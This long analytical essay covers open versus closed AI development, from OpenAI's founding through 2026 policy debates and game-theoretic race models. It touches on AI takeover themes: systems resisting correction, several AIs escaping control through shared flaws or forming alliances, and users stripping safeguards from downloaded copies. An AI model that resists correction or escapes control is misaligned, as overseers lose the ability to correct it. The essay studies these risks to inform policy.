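In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) strongly encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. The version now on its website says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quoted the sentence with "safely" at the end.

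The founders had also privately planned for exceptions. Altman expected continuing discussion about which work to release, and in November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. But he told Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone, without mentioning any exceptions.

### Alexander's careless builder

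Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He doubted that anyone would manage to control a superhuman AI, so he thought the founders were wrong to focus on a Dr. Evil who would use one for his own ends.

He imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they have equal knowledge and resources. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, perhaps because the best researchers understand the danger and join the careful team. If Dr. Good publishes the design before the tests are complete, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person with enough computing power decides how fast AI develops.

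Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and remained easy to control, because many similar systems would then exist and the main question would be who controlled them. He thought a hard takeoff, in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, might prevent that outcome. He compared this to evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers had the principles for an AI as intelligent as a cow, they might reach superhuman intelligence mostly by adding hardware.

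The comparison with evolution is weakened by the fact that people developed nuclear weapons through accumulated knowledge and institutions, without much further change in their brains. The speed of that development is therefore little evidence of how quickly intelligence itself can grow. His point about testing depends less on a sudden jump. Developers have to study a system while it is still weak, because a strong one might resist correction, and publication lets somebody else skip that stage.

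Alexander also argued that concentrated power was a much smaller danger than extinction. Microsoft once seemed unstoppable but lost ground to Apple and Google, and governments can break up or regulate a monopoly. A company could escape them only if its AI grew strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone reacted. That would be a hard takeoff, the scenario in which publishing the research would be most dangerous. This argument works against the fear of a rogue company, but it doesn't address the fear that the government will abuse AI, because it relies on the government to prevent abuse.

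Hibbard (2016) answered in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that he wanted to create overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. His reply depended partly on how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If it needs an enormous amount, a careless company or government could still download the design and run it, but a careless individual could not.

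### Sutskever's email and the move to closed models

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that publishing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour and largely accepted the argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person who has an overwhelming amount of hardware.

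Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup" five minutes later.

Under this interpretation, openness means distributing benefits widely, which a company can do through a free website without publishing anything. This drops most of the scrutiny claim, since customers cannot inspect the system's design, and most of the power claim, since the company still controls the technology. It also lets the company decide when the danger is great enough to stop sharing.

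The need for money also gave OpenAI a reason to be less open. OpenAI (2024) recalled that in early 2017 its leaders realised they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. As a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. It later created a for-profit arm to attract investors, who had an interest in keeping valuable results from competitors.

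OpenAI became less open in stages. In 2019 it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and in 2020 it offered the larger GPT-3 only through a paid interface. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training method. According to Fortune (2023), Sutskever told The Verge that the founders had been "flat out" wrong about open source, because it made no sense to give away something that would become extremely powerful.

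According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, however, Sutskever gave competition as the main reason when the interviewer asked why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret. A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that open source prevents AI's builders from concentrating power. He thought open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible but said that current capability was "not that high". The safety argument of 2016 may therefore justify secrecy about later systems, but by Sutskever's account it was not OpenAI's main reason for secrecy about GPT-4.

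Musk sued in 2024, saying that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. OpenAI replied that the mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI, and published the 2016 emails as proof that Musk knew this. The emails do show that the founders privately expected to become less open. The public knew little of that expectation, because Musk and Altman were giving interviews in favour of open source at the time.

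OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman had conceded that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) said that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on core reasoning tests. The licence lets people use and modify both models freely.

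Altman expected the release to do far more good than harm. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* explained that the company kept the training data private. Two days after the release, the company launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights. OpenAI now publishes some of its weaker models and sells access to its best ones.

### Meta's case and its conditions

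Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave away stronger models than OpenAI did. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable models anyone could download. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the release in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He was frank about the commercial motive. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta's business also did not depend on selling access to models, so giving one away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

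Zuckerberg distinguished accidental from deliberate harm. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people could examine them. He also expected large institutions to keep malicious individuals and small groups in check, because the institutions could run the same models on more computers. He thought secrecy would not stop hostile states, because their spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive.

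Zuckerberg's argument about small attackers is almost the opposite of Altman's in 2015. Altman wanted many AIs of similar strength, whereas Zuckerberg's defence depends on governments and big companies remaining much stronger than everyone else. This is a more realistic view of who has the hardware, but it offers little protection if one of those institutions is the danger.

Zuckerberg had already said in an interview in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta still publishes weights, including those of Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin (2026) describes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* as small enough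 to run on a personal device.

OpenAI and Meta thus arrived at similar policies from different directions. Each decides for itself which models are safe enough to publish. Users who rely on these releases have no assurance that the next model will be open.

### Buterin: only if it is open source

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applied the power claim to technology in general. In *I support it only if it's open source* (2025), he addressed people who oppose radical technologies, such as life extension or genetic enhancement, because they expect the rich to monopolise them. He suggested supporting such technologies only if their developers make them open source.

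He gave several reasons. Anyone could offer an open treatment, so competition would lower its price towards the cost of making it. People in poor countries could become producers and gain skills, which free finished products would not give them. Outsiders could check that a product does what its maker promises, especially if the maker also publishes how it developed the product. And a manufacturer could not disable an open product remotely or leave its owners stranded by going bankrupt.

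Buterin accepted that some technologies are too dangerous to share, and that giving everyone nuclear weapons would probably kill billions of people. But he doubted that there are trustworthy gatekeepers to control access, which is the usual alternative to sharing. His main example was the Soviet Union, which ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against such weapons. Gatekeepers also tend to answer to national governments, which have little reason to treat other countries fairly.

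He therefore proposed two rules. If a technology seems safe only under strict central control, perhaps nobody should develop it. If people mainly fear that a technology would strengthen the powerful, perhaps they should develop it in the open. He lists superintelligent AI among the few technologies he would not push forward, along with weapons and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. His essay therefore supports open source life extension, smart cars and space travel, but not an open source singularity.

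The two rules recommend different things for AI below that level, because it can both help a lone attacker and strengthen a government. Buterin's condition works only if enough people refuse the closed version. He hoped it would catch on because everyone can understand it, whereas people would have to take a more complicated institution on trust. Consumers have rarely insisted on such a condition when the closed product worked better.

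### Finished weights in place of a shared project

Buterin wants to see how developers make a product, as well as the product itself. Cascio similarly hoped in 2004 that the public would read the plans and help shape the result. In an established open source project, a volunteer can send a correction, and if the maintainers accept it, everyone receives it in the next version.

Companies that publish weights, by contrast, usually choose the goals, data and training methods in private and give outsiders the finished model. People can adapt their own copies, but their changes do not normally go back into the original. For example, the company that makes the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported. Doing so did not give the company a say in what Moonshot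 would train next.

With published weights, outsiders can still test a model closely and keep using it whatever its developer decides, which Cascio valued. The largest loss is in participation. Most of these releases lack even Cascio's minimum, a public discussion of what the technology should do, held before its makers finish it.

#### Decentralised projects

Goertzel kept trying to build AI without a central owner. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a network where developers can sell one another AI services for cryptocurrency. In 2024 it joined other cryptocurrency projects to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Goertzel also continued his earlier open source work through OpenCog Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog. None of these projects has produced a general model that competes with the leading ones.

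Other groups have tried to train large models on computers that belong to many people. The main obstacle is that ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the way data centres train models, where thousands of chips exchange results after every small step. Decentralised projects let each site train separately for many steps, then compress the accumulated changes and combine them with those from other sites.

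A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data. The table shows the resulting estimates for two decentralised runs and Meta's 2024 model.

| Model | Who supplied the computers | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | About 30 contributors, approved in advance | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
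| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone who met the technical requirements | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Meta's run used more than 600 times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 and about 80 times as much as Covenant-72B, which came out nearly two years after Meta's model. Leading companies have since used even more to train their models. Decentralised runs are growing quickly, but the public cannot yet use them to build a frontier model.

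They also differ from the home volunteers Cascio had in mind. INTELLECT-1's contributors provided servers with eight data-centre chips each, which few individuals own. Covenant-72B paid its contributors in cryptocurrency according to how much their work improved the model. In both projects the organisers chose the design and the data, so contributors had little more influence over the result than someone who downloads Llama. Supplying computers spreads the cost of a model, but a project would also have to share decisions about its purpose to support the participation claim.

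### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington discussed restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter in response on 24 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort and that the letter had 235 signatories by early August. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his reply on 27 July.

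| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access and customers' control | Open weights widen access and free customers from dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights increase it and spread the gains from AI | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Bans | Opposes them | Opposes them |
| Loss of control after release | Admits that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse | Agrees, and adds that monitoring and safeguards are very difficult |
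| Distillation | A legitimate technique, though the law should deal with unlawful extraction | Wants targeted measures against industrial-scale operations |
| Developing safeguards | Easier when many researchers can examine a model | Not necessarily easier, and perhaps harder |
| Attackers and defenders | Openness strengthens defence | Attackers may gain more, above all in biology |
| Government action | Fund computing and shared tools, and avoid premature restrictions | Test all sufficiently capable models before release, and keep advanced chips from China |

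The disagreement about safeguards is partly about what a safeguard has to do. The letter describes researchers who study a model, find its weaknesses and develop protections. Amodei is concerned about people who don't want protections and can remove them from their own copies. Both could be right, because public research may produce better safeguards for honest users without restraining malicious users. Amodei acknowledged that new training methods might change this and said that tests should settle the question.

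The two sides also differ on when to act. The letter asks for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants mandatory tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but a downloaded model can't be recalled, so the evidence may arrive too late. Amodei acknowledged that testing before release also has a practical weakness, because the tests would have to apply worldwide and the Chinese government would have to take part.

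The letter argues from computer security that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did when the US government hurried to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Each side may be right about its own example, but the same model can be able to help with both cyber defence and biological weapons, and a developer who publishes its weights releases both abilities.

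The letter's argument also shows only that defenders need access, and a company can give them that without publishing weights. In April Anthropic strictly limited the release of Mythos, a model very good at finding software flaws. The signatories could reply that such access is unreliable. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic not to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Nobody can switch a model off for all its users once they have downloaded it, which is an advantage for a hospital that relies on the model but a drawback if the model is dangerous.

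#### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to people who use either. All three benefit if more organisations run their own models. Many smaller signatories build products on open weights. The letter also asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which several signatories sell. Google and OpenAI, which earn money from closed models, held back at first but signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

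Axios also reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim. The measures he does support could also help Anthropic. When OpenAI proposed mandatory testing in June, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* pointed out that such tests favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Amodei's version would reduce this problem by exempting less capable models built by start-ups and universities, but a small company that builds a powerful model would still face it. These commercial interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence from people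 who sell neither chips nor models.

### US policy in December 2026

The United States does not ban open-weight models or require developers to test them before release. A presidential order in June created a voluntary review of advanced models, and in August the White House told companies that the review would not cover open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Existing restrictions mostly concern China. Federal civilian agencies may not use DeepSeek, and in November two Republican committee chairmen urged the government to keep all Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but Hindustan Times reported that it had not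 gone as far as restricting the developers. The administration has acted more firmly on computing power. A rule in force since 19 November requires permission for certain overseas data centres to supply large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, which may delay new models from Moonshot and Zhipu, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Congressional leaders have also agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, expected the defence bill to pass, but it is not yet law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and what they will do about AI is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

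## Models of racing and concentrated power

OpenAI's founders hoped that open AI would prevent a monopoly, while Alexander feared that it would let the least careful builder win. Both effects would result from publication shrinking the leader's advantage. Bostrom traced the consequences in 2017, and economists and AI researchers have since built mathematical models of the race. The models differ on whether openness speeds the race up or slows it down, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how much of a lead survives publication.

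### How a small lead makes safety harder

Bostrom considers laboratories that release their code and ideas continuously and as soon as is practical. Sharing keeps more laboratories close to the leader. Openness might also speed up AI development overall, but he expects that effect to be modest. He gives more weight to two options that the leader would lose.

A lead gives a developer the option to pause for control work that can't begin until the rest of the system is finished, such as the six months of work in Bostrom's example. A leader who is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one who is two months ahead ends up four months behind a rival that skips it. One such rival is enough to overtake the leader. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to skip the work, the chance that at least one is willing is 19 per cent with two close rivals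 and 88 per cent with twenty.

A lead also lets a developer accept a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could tolerate this for a while and use the time to find better control methods or reach an agreement with other developers. In a close race, a developer who made the same choice would lose the lead to a competitor.

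According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race between the United States and China would probably leave less time and fewer resources for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### Who gains power when everyone has the algorithms

Bostrom's analysis partly supports the power claim, because a closer race makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But open algorithms make hardware more important. A company or small group might make a crucial discovery alone, but it is much less likely to acquire most of the world's computing power. Computers are spread across many countries, anyone with enough money can buy them, and governments can control them to some extent. Openness would therefore tie influence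 over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. That may reassure someone who fears a secretive start-up, but it doesn't protect against governments and companies that are already powerful.

But if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness can help a small group win. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ, and all *k* ideas with probability *pᵏ*. For a group of *n* researchers who work together, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ and *qᵏ*.

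If *ry* is 0.001, a group of 100 is about 95 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one idea, but about 860,000 times as likely to find three. The group therefore has an overwhelming advantage when everyone works in secret and needs all three. If two of the ideas are public, a hundred people working separately are together as likely as the group to find the third. Openness may therefore favour outsiders if the bottleneck is an idea, but it favours established powers if the bottleneck is hardware. Bostrom did not know which it would be. Since then, the cost of training leading models has made hardware look like the more important limit, although a much more efficient algorithm could change that.

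#### One world decision-maker or many

Openness also makes a singleton less likely. Bostrom uses this term for a world in which a single coordinated agency makes decisions at the highest level. That agency could be a tyranny or an institution through which many people decide together, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton.

Bostrom's main reason for wanting a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, is that some future technology may make attack much easier than defence, as in his example of a cheap engineered organism. Many independent powers would then have to show restraint indefinitely. He also worries about AIs that can do a person's job and might have feelings. Owners would have an incentive to copy them until the last copy earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that protected their welfare might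 lose the business to countries that did not. Agreement on such problems may be easier when fewer actors have advanced AI.

This argument assumes that the singleton would be decent. If it were cruel or mistaken, nobody outside it could correct it, and Buterin's doubts about trustworthy gatekeepers apply fully to a world authority. Bostrom nevertheless judged that the political effects of a closer race seem negative overall for someone who mainly wants to reduce existential risk.

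### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Altman had told Levy that many AIs would keep the bad ones in check. Bostrom replied that having many AIs doesn't ensure that any of them will serve people. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet.

The AIs might also share a flaw. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control. The chance that all ten escape is about one in ten million if the flaws are independent, but 20 per cent if all ten run the same faulty code. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code, so it may produce more AIs with less variety among them.

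Even sound systems can interact badly. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when fairly simple trading programs helped cause a brief plunge in American share prices. More capable AIs might fail together in less familiar ways, or form alliances. Even if a balance held for a time, one technical breakthrough could end it.

He adds that if several AIs are safer than one, a single developer could build them all and match their abilities more carefully than rivals would. These AIs might resemble one another, but so might AIs that different laboratories built from shared code.

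Bostrom also describes conditions under which the founders' hope might come true. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition could seize control, and the AIs would compete for customers much as companies do. But this probably requires a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Without one, people might seek safety as the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe did, by joining a stronger power's alliance. An advocate of openness who distrusts all central authority cannot easily rely on such a state.

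### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about haste into a mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

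A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 choose the same safety level *s*, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

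Safety depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any capability, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the strongest team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second.

In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

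| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, with *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

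The safest condition is one in which teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to gamble. Which of the other two conditions is worse depends on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

The model has no variable for openness, which could change all four quantities. Published code may bring in more teams, narrow the range of skill (lowering *μ*) and reveal what rivals can do, all of which tend to increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also list the sharing of technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower *e*. For example, when every team knows the others' capabilities, halving both *μ* and *e* in a two-team race can leave the risk unchanged at 42 per cent. If openness also attracts three more teams, the risk rises to 67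 per cent.

### Models in which laboratories share their work

In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Openness also changes what a firm gains by moving faster, so its effect may differ from that of adding firms.

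#### When nobody can get ahead

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a conclusion that conflicts with Bostrom's. Gan models three laboratories during a takeoff that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

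The three laboratories have two reasons to go too fast. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if that cut cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, by at least 0.083. If the three set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

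| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They work separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every laboratory immediately publishes every discovery about capabilities, none can get ahead, so none improves its chance at the prize by hurrying. Each contribution also moves all three laboratories forward and adds to a danger they share. Each laboratory then faces the same trade-off as the whole industry between arriving sooner and increasing the danger, and on average the three slow to the common pace.

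Bostrom had noticed part of this mechanism. He pointed out that a rule requiring openness might reduce investment, because companies could profit less from their own ideas. He discussed this as a possible drawback, since it could slow progress, whereas in Gan's model slower progress makes everyone safer.

Bostrom and Gan disagree about the race because laboratories in Bostrom's account still have something to win. Sharing makes their leads small, but a small lead may decide who builds superintelligence. In Gan's ideal case, no laboratory has a lead. Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this ideal: a delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, private research gives laboratories a reason to hurry again, and foreign rivals can read what the laboratories publish.

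Open-weight releases are even further from full, immediate sharing. A company that publishes a finished model has usually kept the work private for months and may still withhold the methods. Gan's result therefore supports an agreement to share all research immediately, but it doesn't show that today's releases slow the race.

#### Who chooses to publish

*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* gives a simpler calculation that applies better to finished models. It assumes that customers pay a company only for its advantage over the best free model. If the free model is worth 5 to a customer, the company's current model 7 and a planned upgrade 9, the upgrade adds 2 to the company's revenue per customer. If a free model worth 8 is about to appear, the upgrade will soon earn only 1 and the current model nothing, so the company has less reason to build the upgrade. A free model worth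 6 would lower the company's income but not its gain from upgrading. Under this assumption, free models discourage racing only when they surpass the company's current model.

The calculation covers commercial profit, but governments may race for other reasons. A country that had considered itself too far behind to compete might learn enough from published models to rejoin the race. Openness could then reduce competition between companies while increasing it between states.

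*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each team decides whether to publish its work. Each team wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor. If it publishes, outsiders help improve its work, but its competitors benefit too. Suppose a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 6, and either would gain 1 from outside help if it published. The leader would gain only 0.5 from the follower's published work, and the follower would gain 3 from the leader's. The gap of 4 would narrow to 3.5 if only the follower published, and to 2 if only the leader did. The follower therefore publishes and the leader does not.

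*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) likewise found that a firm with a large lead in quality does better to stay closed, while one that is only slightly ahead may gain by publishing. This fits 2026, when the leading American companies kept their best models closed and Chinese competitors published theirs. Neither model covers how publishing affects safety. But if mainly followers publish, voluntary openness will seldom erase the leader's advantage, partly because the leader can use everything they release. This weakens both Bostrom's worry and the power claim.

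*Open Sourcing GPTs* also warns that when good free models exist, only larger firms are likely to find it profitable to develop new ones. Free models may therefore give more people access to AI while concentrating power over its development in fewer companies.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines the release of AI models that can find software vulnerabilities, and its results support Bostrom's view that a lead can protect people. In its model, public release produced a "Red Queen's race", in which both sides keep improving but neither becomes safer. Society was better off with a temporary gap in capability.

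### Hidden rivals, unused leads and closed winners

One reply to Bostrom is that secrecy can also cause a race. A laboratory that cannot see its rivals' progress may assume the worst and hurry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms race when the risk is low and can restrain themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

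Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before the other can respond. This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which knowledge of rivals increases the danger. Bostrom cited that model as a reason for caution about revealing capabilities. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once. Knowledge can make them more desperate, but they can't use it to respond to a rival's moves. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, as real laboratories usually can. In a hard takeoff there might be no time to respond, and the older model would be the better guide.

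This reply supports openness about capabilities, which doesn't require anyone to publish code or weights. Inspectors or public test results could show each firm what the other has built.

Another reply is that a leader may not use its lead for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leader gives up speed for safety until the second team is just short of wanting to compete. It has no other use for its lead, because finishing first by a year is worth no more than finishing first by a day. A real company, however, can turn a larger lead into profit. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a leader may go some way past the safe level before it stops. Bostrom's argument shows only that a lead makes caution possible. The conclusion that secrecy is safer also requires evidence that the likely leader would be cautious.

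In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that those who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. If laboratories that fall behind react the same way, shared research could make them less inclined to take risks by helping them catch up, even while it puts more pressure on the leader. But the game was simplified and left out the money, regulators and colleagues that influence a real laboratory.

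The most serious reply is that a winner who develops AI in secret may be more dangerous than a careless one. The race models count an AI that goes wrong as a disaster, but not one that works perfectly for a tyrant. Suppose, for illustration, that closed development has a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster and, if that is avoided, a 30 per cent chance of tyranny. The combined chance is 37 per cent. If openness raises the first figure to 25 per cent and lowers the second to 10 per cent, the combined chance falls to 32.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should prefer openness. Someone who agrees with Alexander that extinction is much worse than concentrated power should prefer secrecy, since people may eventually overthrow a tyrant. The models do not estimate the chance of tyranny under closed or open development, so they cannot settle the claim about concentrated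 power.

### Openness about safety methods and goals

A laboratory can avoid some of these conflicts by sharing only part of its work. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified, but asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

Bostrom, who favoured openness about safety methods and goals, thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to performance. Developers get frequent evidence of how capable their AI is, but can more easily deceive themselves about how safe it is. An outside critic may correct that optimism. Outsiders may also care more about safety because everyone benefits from it, whereas much of the profit from a more capable AI goes to its owner. Bostrom acknowledged that an unusually conscientious team could lose its focus on safety by admitting less careful contributors, but added that most teams will believe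 they are unusually conscientious.

Sharing a safety method can help even if its developer loses the race, because careless competitors can use it too. But the method may also reveal how to make an AI more capable, and laboratories may respond to a safer technology by going faster. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent increase in the rate of safety learning would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

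Openness about goals works by reducing enmity. In the two-team race, when *μ* is 1 and all capabilities are known, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent without either team having to publish its algorithms. Bostrom suggested that developers could also build trust by owning shares in one another, starting joint projects or appointing a neutral party to monitor progress.

A promise to publish the technology itself is harder to combine with caution. Bostrom noted that a laboratory might safely publish early work, which would spread anyway before it became dangerous, and become secretive near the end. This was close to the plan in Sutskever's 2016 email. But if a laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, its rivals and the public have no assurance that it will share advanced AI. To assure them, it would have to make the promise hard to break, and then it could not stop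 when publication became dangerous.

### Assumptions that decide the result

A small lead matters most if essential safety work has to wait until the AI is nearly complete. A laboratory does not need six free months at the end if researchers can do that work years earlier, or if outsiders with access to early versions can finish it much faster. A hard takeoff makes early safety work more important and outside help less likely to be useful.

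In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms only their future profits. Suppose the risk is constant once the firms pass the safe level, and racing makes both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than restraint does. Permanent restraint is then more profitable only if racing carries a disaster hazard of at least 10 per cent a year. A lower risk could still be intolerable to everyone else. Restraint would be easier for firms that also cared about harm to the public, and might be easier for firms that had to pay for that harm.

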